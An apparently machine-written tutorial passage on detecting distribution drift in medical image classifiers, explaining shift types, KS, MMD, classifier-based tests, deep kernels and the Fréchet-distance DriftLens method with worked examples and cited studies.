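# Statistical drift detection for image models with features from a pretrained network

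## What does a drift detector for images compare?

Drift detection checks whether the images a deployed model receives still resemble those on which its developers validated it. An image classifier's reported accuracy holds only for images like those in its validation set. If the incoming images change, the classifier keeps producing answers in the same format, with no error message. A drift detector compares an older collection of images with a recent one and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. It does not need labels (the correct answers for the images).

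If a hospital that uses a classifier to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays replaces its scanner, the new images can differ in contrast, sharpness and noise even though the patients are the same. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied such a change in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, using PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one manufacturer's scanner and tested them on images from another's, keeping the share of pneumonia cases and the mix of age groups constant. Classifiers trained on IDC images did substantially worse on Philips images, but those trained on Philips images did better on IDC images. The hospital can therefore predict little about its classifier's performance just from knowing that the scanner changed.

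The hospital can't rely on errors to reveal drift promptly, because confirmed diagnoses often arrive long after the classifier has processed the image. The hospital knows when it has bought a scanner, but it may not know when the manufacturer has changed the image-processing software. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated an update that made mammograms sharper. The update immediately changed the balance between the cancers their model detected and the healthy women it cleared.

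### Distributions and how they change

A distribution describes how often each kind of image or label occurs. Here, X is an image and Y is its label, either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". P(X) is the distribution of images, and P(Y) is the share of patients in each class. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given a particular image, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images within a given class.

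A drift detector compares two samples of images, because nobody can observe a distribution directly. The reference sample is a fixed set of images that represents the conditions under which the model was validated, which in the example means X-rays from the old scanner. The window is a batch of recent images, say the last 200 X-rays. Drift is a change in the distribution of incoming data relative to the reference sample, and it comes in several types.

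In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, so the images look different but the probability of each label for a given image does not change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) classifies a scanner replacement as covariate shift, which is a simplification. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats scanner changes separately as "acquisition shift", because they change how the patient's anatomy is turned into an image. The same grey haze might be fluid on the old scanner and a by-product of noise reduction on the new one, in which case P(Y|X) has changed slightly too.

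In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 30% of X-rays with pneumonia and 3% of those without. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 17% chance of having it. If 6% of patients have it, the chance is 39%. The classifier's scores are now too low, although no single image looks new. A detector can still find the change, because the shadow now appears on 4.6% of all images instead of 3.5%.

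Real changes tend to combine several kinds of shift. In Stammel and colleagues' PadChest test images, before they matched the groups, 6.1% of the Philips images showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% of the IDC images. A hospital whose images changed from one group to the other would have covariate shift and label shift at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists simultaneous changes in scanner, prevalence and population between two large chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

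### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

The relation between image and label, P(Y|X), can also change while the distribution of images, P(X), stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this concept shift. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that grade the same image by different rules. Suppose the hospital's classifier correctly flags 60 X-rays in every thousand, and a new guideline then removes the 15 faintest of these cases from the definition of pneumonia. A quarter of the flags are now wrong, although the images have not changed.

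No test on unlabelled images can detect a change in the labelling guideline. Such a test uses only the images, so it gives the same result whichever guideline is in force, and raises an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat" while the images stay the same. In an experiment outside imaging, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) altered only the relation between inputs and outcomes, and none of the monitored quantities changed at all in any window.

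The practical importance of this depends on how often the relation changes while the images stay the same. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) argue in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that, without a reason to believe that the inputs have stayed the same, one can make the weaker assumption that the change will leave some trace in them. For example, Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) note in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that certain patchy opacities, which doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020, might afterwards count as COVID-19 pneumonia. If the pandemic also made such opacities more common, a detector could pick up the increase, but someone would have to label some of the new images to establish that the diagnosis had changed.

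### A batch of images or a single image

Drift detection compares groups of images. It is easy to confuse with out-of-distribution detection, which scores one image at a time for how unusual it is. An X-ray of a hand that ends up in the chest queue is out of distribution, but one such image in a window of 200 is hardly drift. Drift can also occur without any single image being unusual. Suppose the new scanner makes images brighter by 0.3 standard deviations of the normal variation between patients. Many old images were just as bright as the new ones, but the average of 200 new images would differ from the average of 200 old ones by about three standard errors, which rarely happens by chance.

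Because the detector averages over a batch, it can miss a few very odd images in a large one. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered small photographs and handwritten digits in various ways and tested batches of 100 images. Their best method detected 64% of the changes when they altered every image, but only 25% when they altered one in ten, a case for which they suggest outlier detection instead.

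The two cases also call for different responses. The hospital can send a single unusual image to a radiologist and keep using the classifier for the rest, but if the whole batch has drifted, the classifier may no longer be reliable. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software toolkit for checking datasets, recommends running both kinds of detector, and nothing in the evidence suggests that either can replace the other.

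### Why compare features and not pixels

The pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how much their content differs. If a patient stands a centimetre further to the left for an X-ray, thousands of pixels change but the diagnosis stays the same. A small opacity in one lung may change only a few dozen pixels. Pixel comparisons also involve many dimensions, 50,176 for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, and statistical tests for drift lose much of their ability to detect a difference as the number of dimensions grows.

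Changes were harder to detect from raw pixels even on the small images that Rabanser and colleagues used, which have at most 3,072 numbers each. Their test used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions computed from average similarities within and between the samples. With windows of 200 images, the test on raw pixels still detected 32% of the simulated changes, but it detected 45% after an untrained encoder, a network that compresses images, had reduced each image to 32 numbers.

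Most detectors therefore start with a backbone, a neural network that turns an image's pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called the feature vector. Each number records how strongly some visual pattern is present, though few of these patterns have a name. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) read out the 1,024 numbers that each of two public chest X-ray classifiers computes just before its final layer, which converts them into disease scores. The backbone can be part of the deployed classifier, as it was here, or a separate network trained on other images.

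The backbone is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change. If they changed between the reference sample and the window, the features would change even if the images had not.

Many different images produce the same feature vector, so the images can drift without any change in the features. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but guess that it will be very rare unless someone causes it deliberately. Cobb and Van Looveren are more cautious, at least about features from the deployed model, because training may have discarded information that did not help separate the classes in the old data but could matter in the new data.

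### How a difference becomes an alarm

Two samples always differ, even if they come from the same scanner in the same week, so the detector uses a statistical test to decide when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the reference sample and the window come from the same distribution. It then summarizes the difference between the two sets of feature vectors in one number, the test statistic.

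The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Badea and colleagues computed it by shuffling. They took 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, calculated the statistic, pooled all 400, and dealt them at random into two new groups of 200. They did this 999 times. If nothing has changed, the real division into old and new is just one more random deal, and its statistic should not stand out. With b as the number of shuffles whose statistic equals or exceeds the real one, the p-value is

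p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999).

If 19 of the 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, p is 0.02. If none does, p is 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 shuffles. A p-value of 0.02 means that a difference this large would turn up in about one in fifty comparisons between samples from the same distribution, not that the scanner has a 2% chance of being fine.

The hospital has to decide beforehand how small a p-value should trigger an alarm. This cut-off is called the significance level, or alpha, and is often set to 0.05. Alpha is also the probability of a false alarm that the hospital accepts for a single test. At 0.05, about one in twenty windows without drift will raise an alarm. The detection rate, or power, is the share of drifted windows that raise an alarm. For a given test and window size, a smaller alpha lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection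 rate.

### The pipeline

Put together for the hospital, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Staff collect a reference sample from the old scanner. In their chest X-ray experiments of 2024, Roschewitz and colleagues used 2,000 images. If the features come from the deployed classifier, these should not be images that it was trained on, since a network may respond differently to images it has already fitted.
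2. The frozen backbone converts each reference image into a feature vector, and the hospital stores the vectors.
3. Once the scanner is in use, recent images fill a window. They go through the same resizing and the same backbone.
4. The software computes the test statistic from the two sets of vectors.
5. It compares the statistic with a threshold, or the p-value with alpha, which comes to the same thing.
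6. If there is an alarm, someone investigates and acts.

The last step is the least automatic, because the right remedy depends on what has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that simply recalibrating the classifier's outputs can often deal with label shift, but may do serious damage if the real cause is a change of scanner. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that warrants comprehensive re-validation, whereas replacing a scanner with another of the same model may need only a limited check of equivalence.

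Resetting a model's decision threshold can sometimes reduce the effects of drift. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without using its results in patient care. They set the threshold on older data, then tracked a simple output, the share of women the system would have called back for further tests. After about two weeks, this share was 11.3% and 12.3% at the two services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The system still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, so the team reset the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

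The choice of features, test and alarm threshold largely determines how a detector behaves. If the features do not respond to contrast, no statistical test will detect a scanner that alters only contrast, however many images the hospital collects. A test that examines each feature separately can miss a change in how the features vary together. A threshold low enough to catch a slight change in the scanner will also cause false alarms in weeks when nothing changed, which staff will have to investigate.

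## How does a statistical test decide that image features have moved?

Once the backbone has processed the images, the hospital has two sets of feature vectors, one from the reference sample and one from the window. Comparing them would be routine if each vector held a single number, but with a thousand numbers per image, the sets can differ in many more ways. One feature may have shifted a lot, or all of them slightly, and a test that is good at detecting one of these changes may be poor at detecting the other.

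### One feature at a time: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of a single feature between the reference images and the window of recent images. For each value z, it computes the share of images in each set on which the feature is at most z. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares over all values of z. If a feature is at most 0.4 on 60% of the reference images but on only 40% of the recent ones, D is at least 0.2.

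The p-value comes from a formula. For large samples of m and n images, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the probability of a gap larger than D between samples from the same distribution as

p ≈ 2 × (e^(−2t²) − e^(−8t²) + e^(−18t²) − …), with t = D × √(mn / (m + n)).

The formula holds for any continuous feature, whatever its distribution. With 200 images in each sample, t is 10 × D, and p drops below 0.05 when the gap D exceeds about 13.6 percentage points.

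The detector runs the test on each feature and then has to combine the results into one decision. Rabanser and colleagues raised an alarm if the smallest of the K p-values was below alpha divided by K, a rule called the Bonferroni correction. With 1,024 features and 200 images in each set, the gap in at least one feature must exceed 23 points, compared with 13.6 when testing a single feature. For a normally distributed feature, this means a shift of about 0.59 standard deviations instead of 0.34. Extra features therefore make the test less sensitive, though the loss grows slowly. The test takes little compute because the software only has to sort the values of each feature.

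KS responds to any change in a single feature's distribution, including its average, spread and shape, but the true gap cannot exceed the share of images that changed. If 5% of the images in the window show something entirely new and the rest are as before, no feature has a true gap of more than 5 percentage points, however extreme the new values are. The Cramér-von Mises test, a close relative, adds up the squared gaps over all observed values instead of taking the largest one, so it gives more weight to a modest gap that persists over a wide range.

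Neither test can detect a change that affects only how features vary together. Suppose half the reference images have the features (0, 0) and half have (1, 1), while half the images in the window have (0, 1) and half have (1, 0). Each feature equals 0 on half the images in both sets, so both gaps are zero even though the sets have no vectors in common.

### All features at once: maximum mean discrepancy

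Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. It needs a kernel, a function that turns two vectors into a similarity score. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the vectors. The score is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly it falls.

If the reference sample and the window come from the same distribution, a reference image should be about as similar to a recent image as to another reference image. MMD measures how far this fails to hold. Its square is

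MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are two reference vectors, and y and y′ two vectors from the window. To estimate it from samples, the software averages over all pairs but leaves out the pairing of each vector with itself. Those pairings always score 1, so they would make each sample look more coherent than it is. Leaving them out makes the estimate unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many samples. It can also come out negative, although the true MMD² cannot.

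A tiny example with one feature per image shows the arithmetic. The reference features are 0 and 1, the incoming features are 2 and 3, and σ is 1, so the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Two values that are 1 apart have a similarity of 0.6065, values 2 apart 0.1353, and values 3 apart 0.0111. Each sample contains one pair, 1 apart, so both within-sample averages are 0.6065. Between the samples there are four pairs, with similarities of 0.1353, 0.0111, 0.6065 and 0.1353, which average 0.2221. The estimate is

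0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.2221 ≈ 0.769.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so given enough images the test can detect any change in the features. In the example with (0, 0) and (1, 1) against (0, 1) and (1, 0), where KS fails, the true MMD² at σ = 1 is about 0.155. Not every kernel offers this guarantee. DataEval's documentation page *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* recommends the test chiefly for feature vectors of images and video, and also lists a polynomial kernel. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are.

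Least-squares density difference (LSDD) is a related test that compares how densely the two samples' vectors fill each region of the feature space. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two densities, added up over the whole space. LSDD fits a model directly to the difference instead of estimating each density separately.

### From a distance to a p-value

An MMD² of 0.769 means little on its own. The permutation test, which the previous section described for samples of 200, provides a comparison by splitting the pooled vectors into new groups. With only four values, one can list every possible split.

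| First group | Second group | Estimated MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.769 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | −0.645 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 2 | −0.124 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 3 | −0.124 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 2 | −0.645 |
| 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0.769 |

No split gives a larger MMD than the original. But swapping the two groups leaves MMD unchanged, so two of the six splits give 0.769 and the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The test cannot reject the null hypothesis, even though the samples do not overlap.

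The sample size sets this limit, and a different statistic would not help. The KS gap between these samples is 1, the largest possible, and its exact p-value is also 2/6. With three images per side there are 20 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four per side there are 70 splits, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/70, or about 0.029. Four is therefore the smallest equal sample size at which the test can reject at 0.05.

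With 200 images on each side, the number of possible splits has 120 digits, so the software tries a random selection of them. It should count the real split among the shuffled ones. The formula in the previous section does this, and so does *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) when it sets its threshold. DataEval's page instead defines the p-value as the proportion of shuffles that reach the observed value. Leaving out the real split makes hardly any difference with 999 shuffles, but with ten, a window without drift would get a p-value of zero about once in eleven tests.

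The permutation test does not require the features to follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) emphasizes that the test keeps the false-alarm probability at or below alpha for samples of any size, even when the software draws only some of the permutations. The test does assume that the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent images from a single distribution satisfy this assumption, but several X-rays of the same patient generally do not, because random permutations separate images that arrived together.

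### What MMD costs

The software has to compare every vector with every other. With 200 images in each set, that makes 79,800 pairs, and ten times as many images make about a hundred times as many pairs. The shuffles add relatively little computation because the software reuses the same similarities and only has to average them in new groupings.

For large samples, Gretton and colleagues propose a version that uses each image only once. It splits the data into small sets of two reference and two recent images, computes a similarity difference for each set, and averages the results. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of images, but the estimate is noisier. They recommend comparing all pairs when images are scarce and using the faster version when images are plentiful.

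Later work reduces the computation in other ways. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) replaces the shuffles with a statistic whose threshold is known in advance. It runs hundreds of times faster than the standard test but loses a factor of about √2 in power. Gretton and colleagues had also suggested approximating the full table of similarities, but did not know how this would affect the threshold. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) avoids this problem by combining such an approximation with shuffling and recomputing the approximate statistic on each shuffle.

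### Bandwidth and dimension

A very small bandwidth makes all images dissimilar to one another, and a very large one makes them all alike, so the estimated MMD² approaches zero in both cases. In the four-number example, it is practically zero at σ = 0.1 and 0.00035 at σ = 100. A small value does not by itself weaken the test, because the shuffled values shrink too. The test's strength depends on which differences the kernel can still detect. A very wide Gaussian kernel responds almost only to a difference in averages, while a very narrow one responds only to nearly identical images, and few samples contain many of those.

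Gretton and colleagues compromise by setting σ to the median distance between all pairs of vectors in the pooled sample. In the example, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so σ would be 1.5. The estimate changes from 0.769 to 0.722, and the p-value remains 2/6. The permutation test remains valid even though this rule uses the data under test, because the median distance is the same however the pooled sample is split into groups. Gretton and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and the median distance is not guaranteed to match the scale on which the images have changed.

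"Median bandwidth" has different meanings in different software packages and papers. The Gaussian kernel above divides the squared distance between two images by 2σ², with σ set to the median distance, while the formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues divides it by the median distance itself. If the median distance is 10, two images at that distance have a similarity of 0.61 under the Gaussian kernel and 0.00005 under the printed formula. Multiplying all features by ten would change the second result but not the first. Someone comparing two bandwidths should therefore look at detection rates at a fixed alpha rather than at MMD values, which *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes are not comparable across kernels.

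Dimension matters because the kernel depends only on the distance between two vectors, and every feature contributes to that distance. Suppose all features are independent with a variance of 1, and one shifts by one standard deviation. With ten features, the average squared distance between a reference image and a recent one rises from 20 to 21. With a thousand, it rises from 2,000 to 2,001, which is much harder to distinguish from chance variation. KS suits this change better because the shifted feature alone has a gap of about 38 points, well above the roughly 23 needed to detect drift.

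The comparison reverses if all thousand features shift by 0.2 standard deviations. Each KS gap is then only about 8 points, but the average squared distance rises by 40. MMD can do well in high dimensions when the difference is widespread. For example, Gretton and colleagues compared the activity of 12,600 genes in healthy and cancerous tissue, using samples of 25. MMD with a resampled threshold detected the difference in 99% of repetitions, while a multivariate t-test, which compares averages, never detected it. The number of features is therefore of little use for predicting MMD's detection rate unless one also knows how many of them changed.

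### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

Someone who does not know in advance which features will change can use a classifier to find them. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in five steps.

1. Label every reference image 0 and every recent image 1.
2. Shuffle the images and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
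4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

This classifier predicts whether an image is old or new, not whether it shows pneumonia. If nothing has changed, each prediction has a 50% chance of being correct, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. With 200 test images, the test rejects the hypothesis of no change at the 0.05 level if at least 113 predictions (56.5%) are correct.

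The test images have to be separate from the training images. Training on half of each 200-image sample means training on 200 images in total, and with 1,024 features a linear classifier can almost always separate 200 images perfectly, even if their labels are random. The samples should also be the same size, because with 2,000 reference images and 200 recent ones, a classifier that labels every image "old" is right 91% of the time.

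Moving images from training to testing makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but may make the classifier less accurate. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% triggers an alarm in 89% of tests with 200 test images, but in only 64% with 100. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets because of this trade-off. It adds that counting right and wrong answers reduces the test's power, since a confident correct answer counts no more than a correct guess.

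The choice of classifier determines which changes the test can detect, much as the choice of kernel and bandwidth does in MMD. Logistic regression, which gives each feature one weight, would learn nothing from the example with (0, 0) and (1, 1) against (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both features have the same average in both samples. A small neural network could learn to separate the two samples perfectly. Logistic regression on stored feature vectors takes little computing time. Training a network on the images themselves takes far more, and the hospital would have to repeat the training for every window.

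In return, the hospital gets an accuracy, such as 70%, which is easier to understand than an MMD² of 0.02. The classifier also shows staff which images to look at, namely those it most confidently labels as new. MMD gives no comparable indication of which features drifted, according to DataEval's page.

### Learning the kernel

In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) show that the classifier test's statistic, the amount by which accuracy differs from 50%, is itself an MMD. Its kernel is crude, giving two images a score of 1/4 if the classifier assigns both to the reference sample and 0 otherwise. They therefore learn a richer kernel from the data.

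The deep kernel multiplies a Gaussian kernel on the output of a neural network by a second Gaussian kernel on the original input. A small constant ensures that the combined kernel can still detect any change, even if the network learns useless features. Training maximizes the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which for large samples amounts to maximizing the detection rate. A permutation test on images not used for training then gives the p-value.

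Liu and colleagues compared real handwritten digits with digits from an image generator, using 400 of each in the test. The deep kernel detected the difference in 99.6% of tests, compared with 36% for a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, even with a bandwidth chosen to maximize power. A test based on the accuracy of a trained classifier detected it in 65%. They also compared CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had collected to match it. The detection rates were 74% for the deep kernel, 32% for the Gaussian kernel and 45% for the classifier.

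These results do not show that a hospital should learn a kernel for each window. The Gaussian kernel was applied to raw pixels, whereas a drift detector would normally apply it to features from a pretrained network. Learning a kernel also needs many recent images. The CIFAR comparison used 1,000 from each set for training and 1,031 for testing. Liu and colleagues accept that features from another task can work quite well, but only if they suit the difference between the two samples, which is hard to know beforehand.

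### Fréchet distance and DriftLens

A much cheaper approach is to summarize each sample by its average and its spread. The Fréchet distance treats the vectors of each sample as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, which is fully described by a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix contains the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. With b for the reference sample and w for the window, the formula, which gives the squared distance, is

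FD = ‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2(Σ_b Σ_w)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the example with 0 and 1 against 2 and 3, the averages are 2 apart and the spreads are equal, so the result is 4.

The Fréchet distance also reflects changes in how features vary together, because its formula includes their covariances. However, it uses only averages, variances and covariances. If a feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference sample, but is −1 on half the recent images and +1 on the other half, the Fréchet distance is zero, while the KS gap is 34 percentage points.

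*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) presents DriftLens, a complete detector based on this distance.

1. The deployed classifier turns its training images into feature vectors, with 768 numbers each for the vision transformers in the study.
2. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most, reduces each vector to 150 numbers.
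3. The software stores the mean and covariance of these shorter vectors.
4. It draws 10,000 random windows from images that the classifier was not trained on, and computes the distance of each window from the stored values.
5. It discards the largest 1% of these distances and uses the largest remaining one as its threshold.
6. Each new window goes through the same reduction, and an alarm follows if its distance exceeds the threshold.

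The reduction in the second step is necessary because 500 images are too few to determine a covariance matrix for 768 features. However, it may hide a change along a direction in which the training images hardly varied. The practice windows in step 4 must be as large as the real ones, because small samples give noisy covariances, which push the distance above zero even without drift. DriftLens also repeats the calculation for each predicted class. When Greco and colleagues added pictures of the sea to a stream of landscape and city photographs, the distances rose most for images classified as glaciers or mountains and barely rose for those classified as forests.

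DriftLens is fast because it doesn't process the individual reference images again for each window. On a laptop, it took at most 0.2 seconds per window, even with 500,000 reference images and 10,000 recent ones. Greco and colleagues had to limit the reference sample to about 14,000 images for MMD and 8,500 for LSDD to keep them below 30 seconds on the same laptop. KS and Cramér-von Mises were fast enough to use all the training images.

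Greco and colleagues tested the five detectors on 17 combinations of data and classifier, covering text, images and speech, and ranked DriftLens first in 15. Two of the image experiments show why this ranking should be interpreted with caution. In the first, the drifted windows contained 10% sea pictures. In the second, a classifier trained to identify gender from faces of five racial groups received windows with 10% East Asian and Southeast Asian faces, groups absent from its training data. The table gives the share of windows that raised an alarm.

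| Detector | Landscapes, no drift | Landscapes, 10% drifted | Faces, no drift | Faces, 10% drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Cramér-von Mises | 0% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| MMD | 0% | 21% | 85% | 99% |
| LSDD | 0% | 2% | 69% | 98% |
| DriftLens | 4% | 100% | 0% | 19% |

*Windows of 500 images for landscapes and 1,000 for faces.*

DriftLens clearly did best on the landscapes, but it raised a few false alarms. The KS result is about what we would expect, because with 768 features, 6,000 reference images and a window of 500, the Bonferroni rule requires a gap of about 10.6 percentage points, and a new class that makes up 10% of the window cannot produce a true gap of more than 10.

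On the faces, the four other detectors raised alarms in most windows without drift, although their significance level was 0.05. The likely cause is that the reference sample consisted of the classifier's own training images, which, as noted earlier, may yield different features from new ones. The observations would then not be exchangeable, and the tests would be correctly detecting a difference unrelated to drift. MMD's false-alarm rate rose from 25% with windows of 500 images to 99% with windows of 2,000, which fits this explanation. The rate for a valid test would have stayed near or below 5% at every size.

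DriftLens also took its reference sample from the training images, but it set its threshold with images the classifier had not seen, so its practice windows already contained the same difference. Part of its lead therefore probably comes from how it sets the threshold rather than from the Fréchet distance. Greco and colleagues tried other distances with the same kind of threshold, and the Fréchet distance performed best on average, but all the alternatives also relied on means and covariances. They did not try MMD or KS with a threshold from unseen images, which is the comparison a hospital would need to choose between these tests.

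## Which changes can a frozen pretrained network register, and which does it miss?

A drift test cannot detect a change that does not affect the features. It compares distributions of f(x), the vector that the backbone computes from an image x, rather than distributions of the images themselves.

A network that starts by subtracting an image's average brightness from every pixel misses uniform changes in brightness. In an X-ray with an average of 120, pixels with values of 100, 120 and 140 become −20, 0 and 20. If a new scanner makes everything brighter by 30, the pixels become 130, 150 and 170 and the average becomes 150, so the rest of the network receives the same values as before. If the network also divides by the standard deviation of the pixels, it misses uniform changes in contrast too. Only side effects could reveal the new scanner, such as lost detail where the brightest areas reach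 the maximum pixel value.

Training rarely makes a network completely insensitive to a property such as brightness, so the features usually keep some information about it. In principle, two image distributions are never easier to tell apart from their features than from the images themselves. Features give a drift test fewer numbers to compare than pixels do, but this helps only if the change affects those numbers.

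An attacker could look for image changes that leave the detector's features unchanged, and Rabanser and colleagues do not present their method as a defence against such attacks. If the detector uses all the features that feed the deployed classifier's final layer, an attacker who keeps them fixed cannot change the diagnosis. With a separate backbone, however, there may be pixel changes that alter the diagnosis but hardly change the backbone's features.

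### How irrelevant features hide a change

A change can also alter the features and still go undetected. Suppose the new scanner raises the average of one feature by 0.2 and affects no other feature. All features have a variance of 1, and the reference sample and the window contain 500 images each. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two average feature vectors, corrected to be zero on average if nothing has changed. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) analyse this statistic, which is essentially the unbiased MMD² with a linear kernel, in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*.

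With the new scanner, the statistic averages 0.2² = 0.04. This average does not depend on the number of features, because the unaffected ones contribute zero on average. They do add random variation, which we can calculate for the case without drift.

1. The average of one feature over 500 images has a variance of 1/500, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/500 = 0.004.
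2. The square of a normally distributed difference with this variance has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.004, or about 0.0057.
3. With d independent features, the statistic adds up d such squares. Their variances add up too, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √d.

For n images on each side, this gives

standard deviation = √2 × (2/n) × √d = √(8d) / n.

| Features | Standard deviation without drift | Signal (0.04) divided by it | Detection rate at alpha = 0.05 |
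|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0057 | 7.1 | 89% |
| 32 | 0.032 | 1.25 | 32% |
| 768 | 0.157 | 0.26 | 8% |

*The detection rates assume normally distributed features.*

With 768 features, the test raises an alarm in 8% of drifted windows and 5% of windows without drift, so it is nearly useless. The hospital would need about 6,000 images in each of the two samples to bring the detection rate back to 89%.

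A different test might not do better. Ramdas and colleagues show that in high dimensions a Gaussian kernel with a wide enough bandwidth has the same detection rate for a change in averages. They also prove that, for independent features with equal variance, no test can guarantee a higher rate if the direction of the change is unknown. Testing the features one at a time with KS also fails here, because the shift produces a gap of only 8 percentage points and the Bonferroni rule requires about 14.

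In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) found that MMD's detection rate fell as the dimension rose, at every bandwidth they tried, when only one of several independent normal features shifted by a fixed amount. This setup holds constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, which they argue a fair comparison across dimensions requires. Some published experiments suggest that kernel tests lose little power in high dimensions, but they attribute this to simulations in which every added feature also shifts.

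The calculation above is optimistic in one respect, because real features are correlated. In the general formula, the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix replaces d. If every pair of the 768 features had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from 0.157 to 0.46.

### What PCA and whitening gain and risk

The detection rate would rise from 8% to 32% if principal component analysis (PCA), which DriftLens uses, reduced the 768 features to 32 and kept the one that changed. But PCA keeps the directions that vary most, and in this example all features vary equally, so it is no more likely to keep the changed feature than any other. Thirty-two directions chosen at random would preserve, on average, only 4% of the signal.

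Using PCA means assuming that new changes will occur where the old images already differed. This is plausible for a change in the mix of patients, since patients already differed from one another, but less plausible for a new kind of scanner noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, 32 components accounted for about 80% of the pixel variance, but this percentage doesn't measure how much of a future drift the components would preserve.

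Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Suppose one feature reflects the patient's size and has a standard deviation of 10, and another reflects sharpness and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that a new scanner shifts sharpness by 0.2, which is two of its standard deviations. Without whitening, the signal is 0.04 and the random variation is about 0.57, nearly all of it from patient size. After whitening, the signal is 4 and the variation is 0.008.

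Whitening is risky because it requires the whole covariance matrix, and a few hundred images are too few to estimate that matrix for 768 features. DriftLens therefore reduces the number of features first. Ramdas and colleagues cite a proof that Hotelling's test, a classical test that whitens the data, loses all its power as the number of features approaches the number of images. With more features than images, the calculation is impossible. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the reference images barely varied, some of which may contain only rounding errors.

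Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation is safer because it requires only 768 estimates. This would be enough in the size and sharpness example, but it does not remove correlations. A hospital with tens of thousands of old X-rays could instead use them to estimate the full matrix.

### What different kinds of training preserve

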